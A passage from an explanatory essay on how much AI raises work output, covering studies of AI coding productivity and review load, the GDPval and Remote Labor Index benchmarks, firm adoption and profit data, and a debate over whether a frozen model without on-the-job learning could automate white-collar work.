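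Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

AI helped much more with new code than with old. In repositories (collections of code for particular projects) created since 2022, starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. A model's training data may help explain this, because old company code contains private conventions and forgotten decisions that appear nowhere on the web. Nobody has yet separated this explanation from two others, that the newer repositories used more modern technology and that old code is hard for people too.

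The extra code created more checking than people could do. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company responded by having people check less:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

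This resembles the support desk whose staff only glance at the drafts. Still, He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company had to reverse. Their measures could miss slower damage, such as code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval, after the researchers allowed for their size. They didn't go through more rounds of review at this company, but *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites a different study, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

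*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied how much finished software AI tools help produce, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include fewer people secretly using AI.

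The earliest tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30 per cent.

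Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Let A be the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. For a single stage that gives them equal weight, such an elasticity implies

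output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the example shows how ten times as much code needn't lead to many more programs when someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it.

The effect on users was smaller still. Across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, Demirer and colleagues found more new products but no rise in how much people used them in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a larger effect.

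An earlier estimate also shows that a model can write much of the code without raising output much. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers. The study attributed 29 per cent of functions in the United States to AI, and estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. He and colleagues report that the study found the gains went mostly to experienced developers, the opposite of the pattern in customer support. One likely reason is that judging code takes much of the skill needed to write it, while a support agent can judge a suggested reply fairly easily.

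### Whole pieces of work

Studies of assistants can't show how much a model could do alone. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, comes closer because models must produce the kinds of document that professionals produce. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and are based on the work of experts with an average of 14 years of experience. By October 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and scores had been rising roughly in a straight line.

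Models came close to experts on GDPval but did much worse on a different test, described in a paper that appeared the same month. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on complete freelance projects, and the best system matched or beat a paid professional on 2.5 per cent of them.

This is partly because the tests cover different work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 projects that took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or more than 25 hours each on average. They include architecture, video animation and game development as well as data analysis. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about buildings, but far fewer complete sets of architectural files together with the client's brief. A project also counts only if human evaluators judge it at least as good as the professional's version, so a video with one broken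 scene may get no credit even if the rest is good.

Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent, nearly double the 8.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8. That is about 39 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 when the index launched. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new result to July 2026, before the release of Astra. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* acknowledges that the new models also had better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

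A model that scores 16.1 per cent would save clients less than that share of their freelance work, because they don't know in advance which projects will succeed and somebody has to inspect every result. Inspecting a financial analysis may take longer than inspecting a logo. For a 25-hour project, trying the model first saves about three hours on average if checking takes one hour, but loses time if checking takes five.

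Of the two tests, GDPval is closer to office work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context about a task. This supports the view that a user can supply in the prompt what the training data lacks, although collecting that context is often part of the job in an office.

### Adoption and profit

Programmers have taken up AI much faster than most businesses. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 per cent of developers said they used it daily. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031.

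Large companies are further along in adopting AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

That share can stay flat even as the effects grow, because a firm that reported a small effect last year could report a large one now. Firms may also pass savings on to customers or spend them on the tools. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one of its AI coding tools rose in nine months from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 per pull request. Even so, if AI were already replacing large amounts of paid work across the economy, more firms should be noticing it in their profits. The flat share fits the argument in *AI as Normal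 Technology* that firms need years to reorganise around a new tool.

### Would a frozen model be enough?

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect white-collar jobs to be automated within five years. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed that current algorithms are sufficient "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Douglas thought companies would collect those data because the cost is trivial next to the salaries at stake.

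Bricken and Douglas accept that a model is limited by its data, and propose removing the limit one task at a time. Bricken said this would be worthwhile even "if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of what people do on their screens, then using reinforcement learning based on results such as whether a website works and whether people like it. He thinks robots lag behind programming systems mainly because the internet is full of code but has no equivalent record of human movement.

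Patel (2025) replied that such a model would still lack an essential ability, because it would not learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help with his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten on short, language-only tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He still employed people for this work because a human editor can learn from mistakes. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He argued that written instructions don't solve this problem, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a failed attempt and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

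Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. In December 2025 he estimated that continual learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also observes that companies are paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He sees a contradiction in developers' plans, because there is little point in teaching models these skills one by one if they will soon learn them for themselves.

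Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Patel's first essay, doubts that models and people differ so fundamentally. He argues that people learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models can learn the same way through reinforcement learning. Models currently need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but both are improving. He thinks a little extra training would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, and that no one had made this easy for customers. But he agrees with Patel that mass automation of office work is unlikely without further progress.

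Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. For a task that rarely changes, this may be good enough. A firm that has found the right instructions for sorting invoices can reuse them, so the model doesn't need to work them out again.

The support study offers some evidence for Douglas and Bricken's view. The company's data covered skills that nobody had written down as rules, such as knowing when to ask another question, and even GPT-3 could pass some of them on. The small experiments in which a few dozen examples repaired a gap also show that targeted data can be very effective. But in the support study, agents who got a later, more recently trained version of the assistant improved about as much in their first month as agents who got an earlier one, so collecting more data did not visibly make the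 assistant more useful.

Two other results favour Patel, because they suggest that much of the benefit came from employees learning as they worked, which the models could not do. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months and had usually followed its advice still handled chats faster than before they got it. At the software company, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more. Practice can't explain all of that later gain, because the models improved during the same months and busier developers use AI more.

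This also means that a frozen model can become more useful as its users learn what to give it and which answers to distrust. Patel's argument is compatible with this, since he expects many tasks to be automated, but it counts against replacing the employees, because they know how to get good work out of the model.

Higher scores on the Remote Labor Index don't settle the dispute. They came from new models, so they can't show what a frozen model would do. Each project is also separate, like a client's order for a single animation, so the index doesn't test whether a model remembers what someone disliked about its earlier work, as an employer would expect.

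No workplace study has tried what Douglas and Bricken propose. In a fair trial, researchers would record everything that people in one occupation do on their computers, train a model on the recordings, and then have it do the job for a year without further training. If the model kept up as clients, rules and colleagues changed, Patel would be wrong about the need to learn on the job. If its work got steadily worse, the employer could retrain it every month on new records. One commenter on Patel's essay, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects developers to do roughly that, weekly at first and eventually daily. A model retrained daily would no longer be frozen, and the effect on the workers it replaced would be much the same whether or not the retraining counted as learning on the job.
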